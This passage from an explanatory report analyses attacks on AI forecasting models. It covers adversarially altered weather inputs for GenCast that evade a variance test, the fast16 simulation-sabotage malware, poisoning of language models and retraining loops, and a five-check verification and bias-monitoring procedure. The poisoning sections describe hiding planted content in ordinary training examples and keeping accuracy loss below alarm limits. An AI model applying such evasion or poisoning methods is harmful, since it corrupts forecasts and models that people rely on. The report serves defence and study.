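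The chi-square test for variance applies this idea to the weather grid. It divides each value's squared deviation by the variance the defender expects, then adds up the results. If nothing is wrong, the sum is close to the number of values. A much larger sum triggers an alarm. Imgrund and colleagues assumed that the defender knows the natural noise perfectly and that this noise never changes. They gave each attack only as much noise as it needed to reach the extreme. Two older attacks, which other researchers had designed for image generators and robots, needed far more noise, and the test detected them at least 95% of the time in five of six cases.

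Imgrund and colleagues do not state the test's false alarm rate, which makes the 3% hard to interpret. Extra noise can only make this kind of alarm more likely, so the share of attacks found can't be lower than the false alarm rate. If the test used the same setting for all three quantities, the false alarm rate was at most 0.2%, and the test flagged wind and temperature attacks at least about 15 times as often as clean data. If an attack lasted a month, or about 60 twelve-hour states, and each state had an independent 3% chance of an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm would be 84%, compared with at most 11% in a clean month.

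In practice, nobody knows the natural noise that precisely. It changes with the season and with which instruments are working, and a small error in the assumed variance would be larger than the attack's contribution. However, the test measures only the overall size of the deviations. The attacker's changes form a pattern fitted to GenCast's weights, and a test for such patterns might do better. Imgrund and colleagues conclude that statistical detection is not viable, but they tried only this one test.

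### Whether AI weather models should wait

More broadly, they recommend delaying the large-scale use of AI weather models unless the data sources can be fully trusted. They also concede three limits that make a real attack harder than the one in their experiment.

The attacker needs the model's weights, which is realistic at present because developers publish them for many leading weather models. Without the weights, an attacker would have to alter the input data repeatedly and observe how the forecast changes. A thousand attempts, which is few for this kind of attack, would take about 500 days at one forecast every 12 hours. An attacker could also build an imitation of the model from its published forecasts, but this would be slow too.

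Data assimilation is a bigger obstacle. The experiment altered the finished grid, but a satellite operator can change only the raw observations, which data assimilation weighs against other instruments and the previous forecast. Nobody has yet shown that the required pattern would survive this step. Imgrund and colleagues expect future AI models to read the observations directly, which would remove this obstacle.

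Finally, weather services constantly update their forecasts. A false hurricane that appears in one forecast and is gone 12 hours later will cause confusion but probably no evacuation. To keep it in the forecast for two days, the attacker has to repeat the changes at each update. This could become easier over time, because each finished grid influences the next one through the short forecast.

The results are good evidence of a weakness in GenCast, but much weaker evidence that someone who controls one satellite could exploit it. Weather services will also hardly ever be able to trust the observations fully, since rival countries operate the satellites and the older, physics-based models depend on the same data. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put an AI model into regular operation in February 2025 and runs it alongside its physics-based model, so the two forecasts can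 be checked against each other.

Imgrund and colleagues point out that if a weather service consults the physics-based model only when the AI model predicts an extreme, it will never notice a storm that an attacker has hidden. The service has to compare the two models' forecasts every time. A disagreement doesn't prove tampering, because AI models have predicted some extremes earlier than physics-based ones. No one has tested how the same altered grid would affect the physics-based model, but changes fitted to GenCast's weights should affect it less than they affect GenCast.

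### Later attacks on weather and household demand

A second weather study, *Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025), attacked FourCastNet, another AI model, again with full access to its weights. The attack aimed to make the model's forecast for the next day resemble the weather five days ahead. Altering all 20 variables brought the forecast closer to this target than to the real weather, and altering only the temperature near the ground worked almost as well. Changes confined to South America shifted the temperatures there but did not make them match the target, possibly because the model mixes data from neighbouring regions.

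Checking each variable and region separately would have a better chance of detecting the attacks by Arif and colleagues than the overall size of their changes suggests. They describe the changes as smaller than random noise that FourCastNet tolerates. In total, the changes were 0.57 times the size of the noise for the temperature attack and 0.11 times for the South American one. However, the noise was spread over all 20 variables and the whole globe, while the South American attack altered one variable on about 6% of the grid, or 0.3% of all values. Among the altered values, the typical change was about twice as large as the noise in the South American attack and two and a half times as large in the global temperature attack. Arif and colleagues did not test any statistical detector.

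In *INTARG*, Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who has to alter electricity readings as they arrive. The forecasting model predicted household consumption one minute ahead, using data from one household in a public archive and from 25 houses around Austin, Texas. The attacker knew the model and altered fewer than 10% of the time steps, choosing them by the width of the model's uncertainty band.

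Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues report that attacking at selected moments produced an error up to 2.42 times as large as attacking without selecting them. They measured the error only at the attacked steps and did not report the unaltered forecast's error at those steps. They say they selected the moments when the model was most confident, but their program attacked when the prediction band was widest, which normally means the model is least certain. Many of these moments were peaks in demand, when the forecast would have been poor anyway, so part of the larger error may not come from the attack.

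They also ran a detector and reported its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks it found with the share of its alarms that were correct. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that flags every step scores 0.18 if a tenth of the steps are altered. Against the selective attack, the detector scored between 0.02 and 0.25 for the single household and between 0.20 and 0.27 for the Austin houses, so it was of little use. It scored somewhat better, from 0.24 to 0.60, against the attack that ignored timing. A detector probably registers even genuine peaks as unusual, so a defender would do better to compare peak readings with earlier peaks than with an average hour.

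### fast16 and the altered simulations

The best-documented case of output corruption is fast16, malware from 2005 that became public only in April 2026. SentinelOne's report *fast16* (2026) describes a program that loaded when Windows started and changed the instructions of certain engineering software as the computer read them from disk, so that the software calculated with altered numbers. The engineering software's file on disk stayed unchanged, so a hash check of it from a clean computer would have found nothing wrong.

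SentinelOne had to identify the target software from 101 rules the malware used to recognise it. Its researchers checked the rules against a large collection of programs from the period, and fewer than ten files matched two or more rules. The strongest matches were LS-DYNA (crash and explosion simulation), PKPM (structural design) and MOHID (water modelling). The researchers could not tell which calculations the attackers wanted to change.

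Within days, the security blog Reversemode published *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), which described LS-DYNA as the likely target but acknowledged that there was no solid evidence. It guessed that the malware made materials look stronger than they were, so that real parts would fail early.

In May, Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) identified LS-DYNA and a similar program, AUTODYN, as targets. The malware acted only in full-scale simulations of high-explosive detonations, where it lowered the reported pressure inside a uranium core. A nuclear weapon design would therefore have appeared to perform worse than it really did, which is roughly the opposite of the earlier guess. The company's analysts call sabotage of nuclear weapons research almost certain.

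The target country is less certain. In Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests, Likely in Iran* (2026), the physicist David Albright infers that it was Iran from the timing, the focus on uranium and the access the attackers needed, but he does not rule out North Korea or Syria. US National Security Agency tools that leaked in 2017 include the name fast16 in a list of foreign or friendly software that the agency's operators might find on a computer. This suggests, but does not prove, that the United States or an ally wrote the malware.

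Sources disagree about whether, and by how long, fast16 predates Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. SentinelOne puts it five years before Stuxnet, while The Hacker News' *Pre-Stuxnet Fast16 Malware Tampered with Nuclear Weapons Simulations* (2026) puts it two years before Stuxnet's earliest known version. Zero Day treats the two as contemporaries because work on Stuxnet had begun in 2005.

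No public evidence shows what the engineers concluded from the false results, or whether they ever found the malware. Albright thinks they would have wasted time on a nonexistent problem, and he doubts that the errors reached any real device. Symantec leaves open whether the results showed a false failure, a false success or just odd numbers. Its analysts noticed that the attackers first supported a newer release of the software and later added an older one, possibly because the engineers distrusted the results and went back to the older release.

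### Why fast16 copied itself to neighbouring computers

A second calculation on a clean computer would have given different numbers. SentinelOne writes that this check would have defeated the fast16 malware's sabotage, and thinks this is why the malware spread. It copied itself to other Windows machines on the local network, using weak administrator passwords and the login of whoever was working at the infected computer. An engineer who repeated a simulation on another infected machine would have got the same false result and taken it as confirmation.

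The malware did not install itself on computers where it found any of 18 security products, and Symantec found that it was designed to stay inside the local network. A colleague at another institute could therefore have exposed it by running the same input file through the same software and comparing results. A comparison within the engineers' own building probably would not have worked, because computers on the same network usually share passwords and protection. Virus scanners would have been no substitute for an outside comparison. Someone uploaded a copy to VirusTotal, a public scanning service, in 2017, and SentinelOne reports that only one of the service's many scanners classifies it as malicious even now.

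No evidence suggests that fast16 ever affected a forecast. But forecasting programs also multiply and add long lists of numbers, and an attacker with the same access could alter those numbers. The supplier's two-weight rule is easy to check with a pocket calculator, but a neural network with millions of weights is too large to check that way, so someone has to arrange the second calculation in advance.

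### Processors that miscalculate by accident

Some processors give wrong results without an attacker or an error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. In *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), Dixit and colleagues at Facebook described a core (an independent calculating unit of a processor) that calculated the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156. The same core calculated other powers correctly.

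Such faults are rare in any one computer, but a large data centre is likely to have some. Wang and colleagues tested more than a million processors at the Chinese company Alibaba and found that about 3.6 in every 10,000 were faulty (*Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, 2023). At that rate, a supplier with one processor has about a 1 in 2,800 chance that it is faulty, and a supplier with 1,000 has a 30% chance that at least one is.

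Training a large model uses thousands of chips for weeks, so it is more exposed to silent data corruption than a single forecast is. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 graphics processors, and attributes six of them to silent data corruption. That count excludes errors that nobody noticed. For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma and colleagues trained language models on machines that a cloud provider had removed from service, and compared them with models trained on healthy machines. Most of the errors were small, but the models could end up with different weights, and in some cases the training loss suddenly jumped.

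An accidental fault of this kind is confined to one core, so repeating the calculation on any other computer is usually an adequate check. Repeating it on the same core may reproduce the error. To detect deliberate tampering, the second computer must also be one the attacker can't access.

### A verification procedure

Five checks catch most kinds of error in inputs and calculations. Each check misses some kinds, but at least one of the others catches those, unless every source of a reading is false in the same way.

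| Check | Fault it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Signed inputs | Readings altered on the way from the instrument | Readings that were false before signing |
| Withholding one source at a time | A forecast that depends on one false source | False sources under different names with one owner |
| Recalculation on separate hardware and software | Altered arithmetic, faulty processors, altered output files | False inputs and poisoned weights |
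| Test cases with known answers | Changed weights or software, permanent processor faults | Tampering limited to special conditions |
| Sums and conserved quantities | A result altered without the values that depend on it | Changes that keep all the values consistent |

If the meter digitally signs each reading, any later change to the reading makes the signature invalid. The signed message should include the time and a serial number, since an attacker could otherwise record a genuine reading on a mild day and send it again on a cold one. Like the hashes of a stored archive, signatures cannot expose a reading that was already false when it was signed, such as one from a heated sensor or from a satellite operator that falsifies its own data.

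To find a false source, the supplier can rerun the forecast, leaving out one source at a time. Suppose its model uses the average temperature of three weather stations and lowers the forecast by 8 MWh for each degree. One station reads 3 °C too high, so the average is 1 °C too high and the forecast is 8 MWh too low. Leaving out that station raises the forecast by 8 MWh, a larger change than the 4 MWh drop from leaving out either of the accurate ones.

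Leaving out one station at a time gives a misleading result if two of the three stations read 3 °C too high. The forecast falls by 8 MWh when the accurate station is left out and rises by 4 MWh when either of the other two is left out, so the accurate station looks like the faulty one. If one company operates both inaccurate stations, the supplier should leave them out together, which raises the forecast by 16 MWh. An accurate but unusual station can also stand out, so the supplier should know how much each station normally moves the forecast before treating a difference as suspicious.

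For a global weather model, this means repeating the data assimilation once for each satellite operator, leaving out that operator's satellites. Each repeat has to begin before the suspected attack started, because later forecasts may already contain false data from the same satellites. This takes a lot of computing, and no experiment has yet tested it against the changes that Imgrund and colleagues designed.

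Recalculation needs a computer with its own administrator and passwords, and no connection to the main model's network. It should have a different operating system and type of processor and, if possible, run a program that someone else wrote for the same formula. The operator copies the weights and inputs to this computer, repeats the forecast, and compares the main model's result and the new one with the published figure. In the earlier example, where an attacker subtracts 15 MWh from every forecast, this comparison reveals the full error on the first day.

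Two uncompromised computers rarely produce exactly the same forecast, because they round after every step and may add the numbers in a different order. The operator can run the model on both computers for 100 past days and set the limit above the largest difference. For example, a neural network's forecasts might differ by up to 0.01 MWh, in which case a limit of 0.1 MWh would be ample. Models such as GenCast, which start from random numbers, need the same random numbers on both computers. Otherwise the operator can only compare the averages of many runs, and random variation may hide a small change.

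If recalculating every forecast is impractical, the operator can recalculate on randomly chosen days. If each day has a 10% chance of being chosen, an attacker who alters every forecast has a 4% chance of going undetected for a month. An attacker who alters a single forecast has a 90% chance of going undetected, so the operator should always recalculate before a large purchase or an unusually cold day.

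Test cases are stored inputs whose correct answers the operator has already computed on a trusted machine. The operator runs them regularly on every core, since a test that runs only on healthy cores can miss a faulty one. The usual short examples would not have exposed the fast16 malware, because it stayed inactive in crash simulations and small trial calculations. The test cases for a demand model should include heatwaves, holidays and the highest demand on record, and they should run in the same way as ordinary forecasts so that malware cannot distinguish them.

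Many forecasts must also satisfy simple equations. If the model forecasts 410, 350 and 264 MWh for the town's three districts, the total must be 1,024 MWh. A published total of 1,009 MWh means that someone or something changed it afterwards. Simulations of physical processes must satisfy more such equations, because mass and energy are conserved. Symantec's analysts note that fast16 altered single output values, leaving them inconsistent with dependent values, and that an expert might have noticed this in a graph that looked reasonable to anyone else.

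This last check works much better for altered outputs than for altered inputs. In the Katrina experiment, Imgrund and colleagues tried to change only the wind, but GenCast moved the area of low pressure along with it, so the false storm was consistent. AI weather models also do not conserve mass and energy exactly even when nobody interferes, so an operator has to record the usual size of the imbalance and look for departures from it.

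## Working out how far a planted error grows

The checks above can show how far off a reading, a weight or a result is, but the damage depends on what happens to that error afterwards. It can grow over the horizon of a single recursive forecast, or add up over many forecasts when someone acts on each of them. It can also carry over into the next model when forecasts or other model-generated data end up in the training records. An error that fades quickly in one of these cases may grow without limit in another.

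### A false reading in a recursive forecast

Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models*, worked out what an attacker can achieve by changing the past values that go into a fixed model. Despite the title, their attacker leaves the training data alone, so the altered values are adversarial inputs. The model is autoregressive, meaning that it forecasts a series from the series' own recent values, and its forecasts are recursive. Their example uses two past values:

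forecast = 0.5 × latest value − 0.6 × the value before it

Monday's value is 1 and Tuesday's is 2. The last column shows what happens if someone raises Tuesday's value to 2.1.

| Day | Calculation | Forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | 0.5 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 | 0.4 | +0.05 |
| Thursday | 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 2 | −1 | −0.035 |
| Friday | 0.5 × (−1) − 0.6 × 0.4 | −0.74 | −0.0475 |

The changes follow the same rule as the forecasts. Thursday's change, for example, is 0.5 × 0.05 − 0.6 × 0.1 = −0.035. The calculation doesn't use the original values, so an extra 0.1 on Tuesday has the same effect in any week, and an attacker can work out all the later changes in advance.

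The attacker does not need to steal the model either. Someone who sees the three forecasts, knows Tuesday's value and knows that the model uses two past values can solve for both weights. A supplier who publishes recursive forecasts from such a simple model therefore also reveals its weights.

An attacker who controls two past values can control only two forecasts. With no other limits, the attacker could make the model forecast 1 for Wednesday and 10 for Thursday, but Friday's forecast would then be 0.5 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 4.4. Real attackers also have a budget. Alfeld and colleagues give the example of a paper mill that turns on heaters or cuts production to influence a forecast of electricity use. The mill's readings would be true, so the attack could not be detected by checking digital signatures or comparing the readings with a second meter.

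For a more realistic test, they fitted a model that predicts from five past values to US natural gas prices from 2014, then forecast the next ten days. One simulated attacker wanted the forecast to show spikes of 0.15 on the fifth and tenth days, and another wanted dips of the same size. Each could raise past prices by at most 0.1 in total and could not lower them. The first attacker came very close to the best result the model allows. The second produced the later dip but not the earlier one, because producing both would have required changes beyond these limits.

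Alfeld and colleagues present this single example as a plot, without error figures. Their attacker sees all the past prices before changing any, and one who has to alter each reading as it arrives can do no better. In simulations with 1,000 random models, the calculated attack clearly beat the best of 100 random attacks.

### When an error fades, persists or grows

The simplest autoregressive model multiplies the latest value by a single weight a. An error in that value then changes as follows:

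error after k steps = aᵏ × initial error

The table follows an error of 10 MWh.

| Weight | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 26 | 174 |

When a model uses two past values, the growth of an error depends on the solutions of an equation instead of a single weight. Errors fade if every solution is smaller than 1 in size, and they grow if any is larger. For the model by Alfeld and colleagues, the equation is z² = 0.5 × z − 0.6. Its two solutions are complex numbers with a size of √0.6, or about 0.77, so an error changes sign now and then and shrinks by about a quarter per step on average. Analysts usually use only models in which errors fade.

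The town's demand rule is a borderline case. Its weights, 0.6 and 0.4, sum to one, so z = 1 is a solution. If today's reading is 50 MWh too high, the recursive forecast is 30 MWh too high for tomorrow and 18 MWh for the day after. By the sixth day, the error is down to 2 MWh. On the seventh day, the false reading returns as last week's value and the error jumps to 21 MWh. The swings gradually die down, and the error settles at 14.7 MWh for good. (The rule preserves the sum of the latest error and 0.4 times the six before it. Once all seven errors are equal, this sum is 3.4 times the error, and 50 / 3.4 = 14.7.)

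The error lasts only because the model uses its own earlier forecasts as inputs. If the supplier instead makes a new one-day forecast every morning from genuine readings, the single false reading raises the forecast by 30 MWh the next day and by 20 MWh a week after the false reading, and then has no further effect.

An error that eventually fades can still grow at first. With weights of 1.5 and −0.6, the solutions again have a size of 0.77, but an initial error of 10 MWh rises to 15 and then 16.5 MWh, and falls below 10 only at the sixth step. Someone who needs a three-day forecast should therefore calculate the error at each step. The easiest way is to add 1 MWh to each input in turn and record how the forecast changes at every step. The result is exact for a linear model on any day, but for a neural network it holds only for small changes and for inputs similar to those in the test.

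### Weather and other chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, two almost identical states drift apart at a roughly exponential rate, as the meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed in 1963 with a much simplified model of moving air. While the error is small, its typical growth is

error after t days = initial error × 2^(t / doubling time)

If errors double every two days, for example, an error of 0.1 °C becomes 0.8 °C after six days and 3.2 °C after ten. The growth slows and stops once the forecast is no better than a map picked at random from the same season. Until then, making the initial error ten times smaller delays a given forecast error by only 3.3 doubling times, or less than a week.

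The formula describes typical errors, but an attacker can look for changes that grow much faster. The tiny changes that Imgrund and colleagues designed for GenCast produced false extremes within two days, much sooner than ordinary doubling would. This fast growth may be due more to the neural network than to the atmosphere. As with the town's forecast, each update with genuine observations removes part of the error.

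### An error in the model itself

False training records can change a weight, as the screening example showed, and a wrong weight affects every step of a recursive forecast. Suppose a cold spell has raised the town's demand to 100 MWh above normal, and the excess usually shrinks by a tenth each day. A sound model has a weight of 0.90 and forecasts an excess of 100 × 0.90ᵏ MWh k days ahead. Suppose an attacker has raised that weight to 0.92.

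| Days ahead | Excess with 0.90 (MWh) | Excess with 0.92 (MWh) | Gap (MWh) | Forecast too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 92.0 | 2.0 | 2% |
| 5 | 59.0 | 65.9 | 6.9 | 12% |
| 11 | 31.4 | 40.0 | 8.6 | 27% |
| 20 | 12.2 | 18.9 | 6.7 | 55% |
| 30 | 4.2 | 8.2 | 4.0 | 93% |
| All future days together | 900 | 1,150 | 250 | 28% |

Because the current excess is 100 MWh, the gap in MWh equals the gap as a percentage of the current excess. It starts at 2%, peaks at about 9% on the eleventh day, and then shrinks because both forecasts approach zero, but the relative error, in the last column, keeps growing.

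The totals come from the formula for an endless sum of powers:

a + a² + a³ + … = a / (1 − a)

The sum is 0.90 / 0.10 = 9.0 times the current level for a weight of 0.90, and 0.92 / 0.08 = 11.5 times for a weight of 0.92. A small change in the weight matters more when the weight is closer to one. Moving it from 0.97 to 0.99 would raise the sum from about 32 to 99 times the current level.

A false reading that raises tomorrow's forecast by the same 2 MWh does much less harm. Its effect fades by a tenth each day and adds up to 20 MWh over all future days, compared with 250 MWh for the altered weight.

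The shift from 0.90 to 0.92 would also be hard to notice. With two years of daily records, the fitted weight has a standard error of about √((1 − 0.90²) / 730), or 0.016, so a model fitted to clean data could easily be off by 0.02 by chance.

On the other hand, this attack might barely affect a supplier who buys power one day at a time. The altered forecast is too high after days of above-average demand and too low after days of below-average demand, so the errors mostly cancel over a year. The people at risk are those who make a large purchase during a cold spell based on a long forecast. An attacker who wants to harm the daily buyer needs errors that are always in the same direction.

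### Bias and noise over many forecasts

Random errors partly cancel when someone adds them up, while a bias does not. For n forecasts with independent errors,

accumulated noise = √n × noise of one forecast

accumulated bias = n × bias of one forecast

The square root appears because independent noises add by their squares. The two totals are equal when

n = (noise / bias)²

If the bias in each forecast is a tenth of the noise, the accumulated bias equals the accumulated noise after 100 forecasts. The table shows this for the town's daily forecast, with a noise of 30 MWh and a bias of 3 MWh. The accumulated noise can be positive or negative, so the noise column gives its standard deviation.

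| Days | Accumulated noise (MWh) | Accumulated bias (MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 3 |
| 25 | 150 | 75 |
| 100 | 300 | 300 |
| 365 | 573 | 1,095 |
| 1,000 | 949 | 3,000 |

For the 15 MWh that someone subtracted from every forecast in an earlier example, the totals are already equal after four days.

Forecast errors are often not independent. A model that misses the start of a heatwave will probably be wrong in the same direction the next day. If half of each day's error carries over to the next, the accumulated noise over long periods is about 1.7 times as large as it would be if the errors were independent, and the bias of 3 MWh takes about 300 days to match it. A supplier who ignores this will overestimate how clearly the bias stands out from the noise.

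### Stock levels and budgets

Whether the errors actually add up depends on the decisions people base on them. Suppose a hospital uses about 1,000 bags of saline a day and orders the number that its model forecasts, again with a noise of 30 and a bias of 3:

stock tomorrow = stock today + order − use

If the hospital always orders exactly the forecast, the errors add up in its stock. After a year, the bias has added 1,095 bags, slightly more than a day's use, and the hospital may start to run out of space or throw away expired bags. A bias toward low forecasts would use up the stock instead.

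Most hospitals would count their stock and adjust the order. If the manager removes a fifth of any surplus with each order, the surplus from the bias stops growing at 15 bags, because each order then removes the 3 bags that the bias adds. Random errors make the stock vary with a standard deviation of 50 bags, so a surplus of 15 would not attract attention. The adjustments that offset the bias add up to about 1,095 bags over a year, give or take 573. A manager who records them is more likely to notice the problem than one who looks only at the stock. This assumes an accurate count, since an attacker who can falsify the stock record can disable the correction.

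A supplier has fewer chances to correct an error in its annual budget. At €80 per MWh, a forecast that is 3 MWh too high every day makes the budget €87,600 too large, or 0.3% of about €29 million. Each quarter, the supplier can replace the forecasts for the past three months with its actual spending, which removes a quarter of the error. It cannot recover money it committed on the basis of the first budget. If the forecasts for the rest of the year come from the same model, they are still too high.

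A small bias adds almost nothing to the cost of some decisions. If the supplier pays the same penalty per MWh whether it bought too much or too little, its cost depends on the average size of the errors, and a bias of 3 MWh raises that average only from 23.9 to 24.1 MWh. A trader who knows the direction of the error can still profit from the full 1,095 MWh.

### Forecasts that return as training data

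Model-made numbers often enter an archive for innocent reasons. When a meter fails, for example, someone may fill the gap with the model's forecast. At the next retraining, the model then learns partly from itself. Suppose each retraining uses only new records, a share m of the outcomes comes from the previous model, and those days are otherwise like the rest. For a fitted line such as the one in the screening example,

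error after retraining = m × error before + newly planted error

This is the formula for a recursive forecast with a single weight, except that m replaces a. In the screening example, a hundred inconspicuous records lowered the slope by 0.16. If the attacker then stops and 30% of the outcomes are model-made, the error falls to 0.05 after one retraining and 0.01 after two. If the attacker causes the same shift in every round, the error settles at 0.16 / 0.7 = 0.23. With 90% model-made outcomes, it would settle at 1.6, and with 100% it would grow by 0.16 each round without limit.

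A forecast can also affect the archived data by changing the outcomes it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (2020) calls such predictions performative. For example, a traffic forecast can change which roads people take. Suppose an attacker raises a hospital's forecast by ten patients. The hospital opens ten extra beds, and doctors fill four of them with people they would otherwise have sent home. The recorded forecast error is then only six, and the other four patients enter the next model's training data as real demand. If the attacker keeps adding ten and doctors keep filling 40% of the extra beds, the forecast settles at 10 / (1 − 0.4), or about 17 patients, above what demand would have been without the attack.

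Traffic forecasts tend to have the opposite effect, because a falsely predicted jam keeps drivers away and makes the error look larger than the one the attacker planted. People may also take time to respond to a forecast, as *Performative Time-Series Forecasting* (2023) points out for forecasts of COVID-19 deaths and people's movements. Repeated retraining can converge to a model that no longer changes, but if an attacker is interfering, that model can be wrong. To separate the planted error from the effect of the response, a hospital has to record what it did in response to each forecast as well as how many patients came.

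### Model collapse

Language models face this loop on a larger scale because they train on web pages that earlier models partly wrote. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Later models trained without any of the original text became worse at predicting real Wikipedia articles. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

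When models learn from earlier models' output, rare events disappear first. Suppose one day in 1,000 brings extreme heat, and each model generates two years of artificial days that are the next model's only training data. There is a 48% chance that the first model's two years include no such day, which would leave later models no examples of extreme heat to learn from. Shumailov and colleagues also proved that repeatedly fitting a bell curve to a fixed number of samples from the previous curve eventually shrinks its width to zero.

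*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) found that a model repeatedly retrained on its own output collapses after roughly as many rounds as there are samples in each round. With 730 daily records per round and one retraining a month, that would take about 60 years.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that most such experiments discard the old data after each round, whereas real archives grow. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. The error rose from round to round when new model-written stories replaced the old data, but stayed level or fell when they were added to it. One type of image generator slowly became worse even when all the data was kept.

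They also compared the two cases for linear regression, where only the first batch is real and each model produces the next batch. If c is the model's expected squared error after the first fit, not counting the noise in the outcomes, then after n rounds

error when data are replaced = c × n

error when data accumulate = c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The second sum never exceeds 1.645. After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times c in the first case and about 1.63 times c in the second. The second error grows more slowly because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the data. The tenth batch, for example, is only a tenth of the data, so its noise moves the weights a tenth as much as the first batch's noise did and adds a hundredth as much squared error.

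Later work has qualified this result. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated data still performs worse than one trained on real data alone. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse. *Position* (2025) considers the threat oversimplified. The dispute is partly about terminology, as the same paper counts eight definitions of model collapse, some of them conflicting. A model whose error levels off at 1.6 times its original value has collapsed under some definitions but not others.

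The share of synthetic data may also matter less than its source. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studied networks of models that learn from each other. A model trained only on another model's output did not collapse if that output could be traced back to stable sources.

For an archive that keeps receiving measurements, the most relevant analysis is by Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*. In their setting, every round adds real and model-made data, and nobody deletes anything. They proved that the model approaches the truth under fairly general conditions:

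distance from the truth after t rounds ≤ constant × t^(−s)

Here s is the smaller of two numbers, the share of real data and a measure of how fast the method learns from clean data. (If the two are equal, the limit is slightly higher.) The guarantee can be very weak, since with 10% real data the limit halves only after 1,024 times as many rounds. A small language model did better than this limit suggests. With 10% real text, it kept improving over 50 rounds, while without any real text its output lost almost all variety.

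The guarantee assumes that the real data are sound. Wang and colleagues showed that if the data have the same bias in every round, the model converges to the biased version of the data. A meter that always reads 15 MWh too high would have this effect, and collecting more data from it would not help. If the bias in the new data gradually disappears, the model recovers, but no faster than the bias shrinks.

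### Deliberate errors in a retraining loop

None of these experiments involved an attacker, and the limit that Gerstgrasser and colleagues derived assumes random errors with an average of zero. Their formula for the weights also shows what a planted error would do, although they did not use it for this purpose. An error in batch i changes the final weights by 1/i of its original effect. If an attacker shifts a weight by the same amount p in every batch, the total after n rounds is

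p × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

This sum has no upper limit but grows slowly, reaching 2.9 after ten rounds and 5.2 after 100. If the formula also held for the weight of 0.90 in the cold-spell example, a shift of 0.02 per batch would raise the weight to 0.96 after ten rounds. After 83 rounds, the weight would pass one and errors in the forecast would no longer fade. If the data were replaced each round instead, the weight would reach one after five rounds.

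Under the same formula, an error in the first batch keeps its full effect forever, because every later batch comes from a model that learned it. Keeping the original data protects against collapse but also preserves whatever an attacker planted there. The oldest records are therefore worth screening most carefully if a model may have generated later ones.

The closest experiment with a real attack in the retraining loop used image generators. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) simulated users picking their favourite images, which were then used to train the next generator. When the users preferred aeroplanes and chose honestly, the generator produced more aeroplanes in each round. When an attacker reversed 20% of the choices in a calculated way, the generator ended up producing mainly unpopular subjects, such as horses and ships, and the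 average rating fell further with each round. The images still looked about as good as before. Adding real images moved the mix of subjects back towards that of the real data, but did not restore the mix the users preferred.

Planted text does not always survive even one step of such a loop. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, poisoned language models and had them answer ordinary questions, as developers do to produce training data for the next model. Fewer than 0.1% of the answers contained the planted content, because hardly any of the questions concerned its topic. Hiding the content inside ordinary training examples made it spread far more, and the next model was affected about as badly as the first. The experiment covered only one transfer between models, so it does not show whether the effect grows over many rounds.

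By analogy, a backdoor in a forecasting model would probably not spread through data gaps that the model filled on ordinary days, because the trigger would be missing, but a constant bias would affect every gap it filled.

Other researchers have attacked models that learn continuously from new data, where the model's own output does not feed back into that data. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, found that an attacker who cannot see future records can do nearly as well as one who knows how the data are generated. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (2021) describes an attacker who prepares the model over many small updates so that a later poisoned batch does more damage. During this preparation, the attacker keeps the loss of accuracy below a chosen limit to avoid triggering an alarm.

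No one appears to have published a test of deliberate errors in a forecasting model that retrains partly on its own forecasts. A supplier can run a simple version on an old copy of its archive by adding 3 MWh to one meter's readings from a certain date onward, then repeating the last 24 monthly retrainings with and without the change. At each retraining, it fills gaps in the readings with forecasts from the model being tested. The difference between the two final models is the accumulated effect of that error, though a cleverly chosen error could have a larger effect.

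## Monitoring forecasts for a small persistent bias

Some false records and altered calculations will get past every earlier check, so the supplier also has to monitor the forecast errors. If the recorded outcomes are genuine, a lasting bias eventually shows up in those errors. How long that takes depends mainly on the size of the bias relative to the noise.

### How many forecasts reveal a bias

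The town's daily forecast has a noise of 30 MWh. The average of n independent errors has a standard deviation of only 30 / √n, so it becomes a more precise measure of the bias as the days go by. A common test raises an alarm if this average lies more than 1.96 of its own standard deviations from zero, in either direction. A sound forecast then has a 5% chance of a false alarm. To have an 80% chance of an alarm (statisticians call this 80% power), the true bias must exceed that limit by another 0.84 standard deviations:

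bias = (1.96 + 0.84) × noise / √n

Solving for n gives

n = 7.85 × (noise / bias)²

| Bias per day | Share of the noise | Days needed | Accumulated bias by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 MWh | 0.5 | 32 | 480 MWh, or 16 times the noise |
| 3 MWh | 0.1 | 785 | 2,355 MWh, or 79 times the noise |

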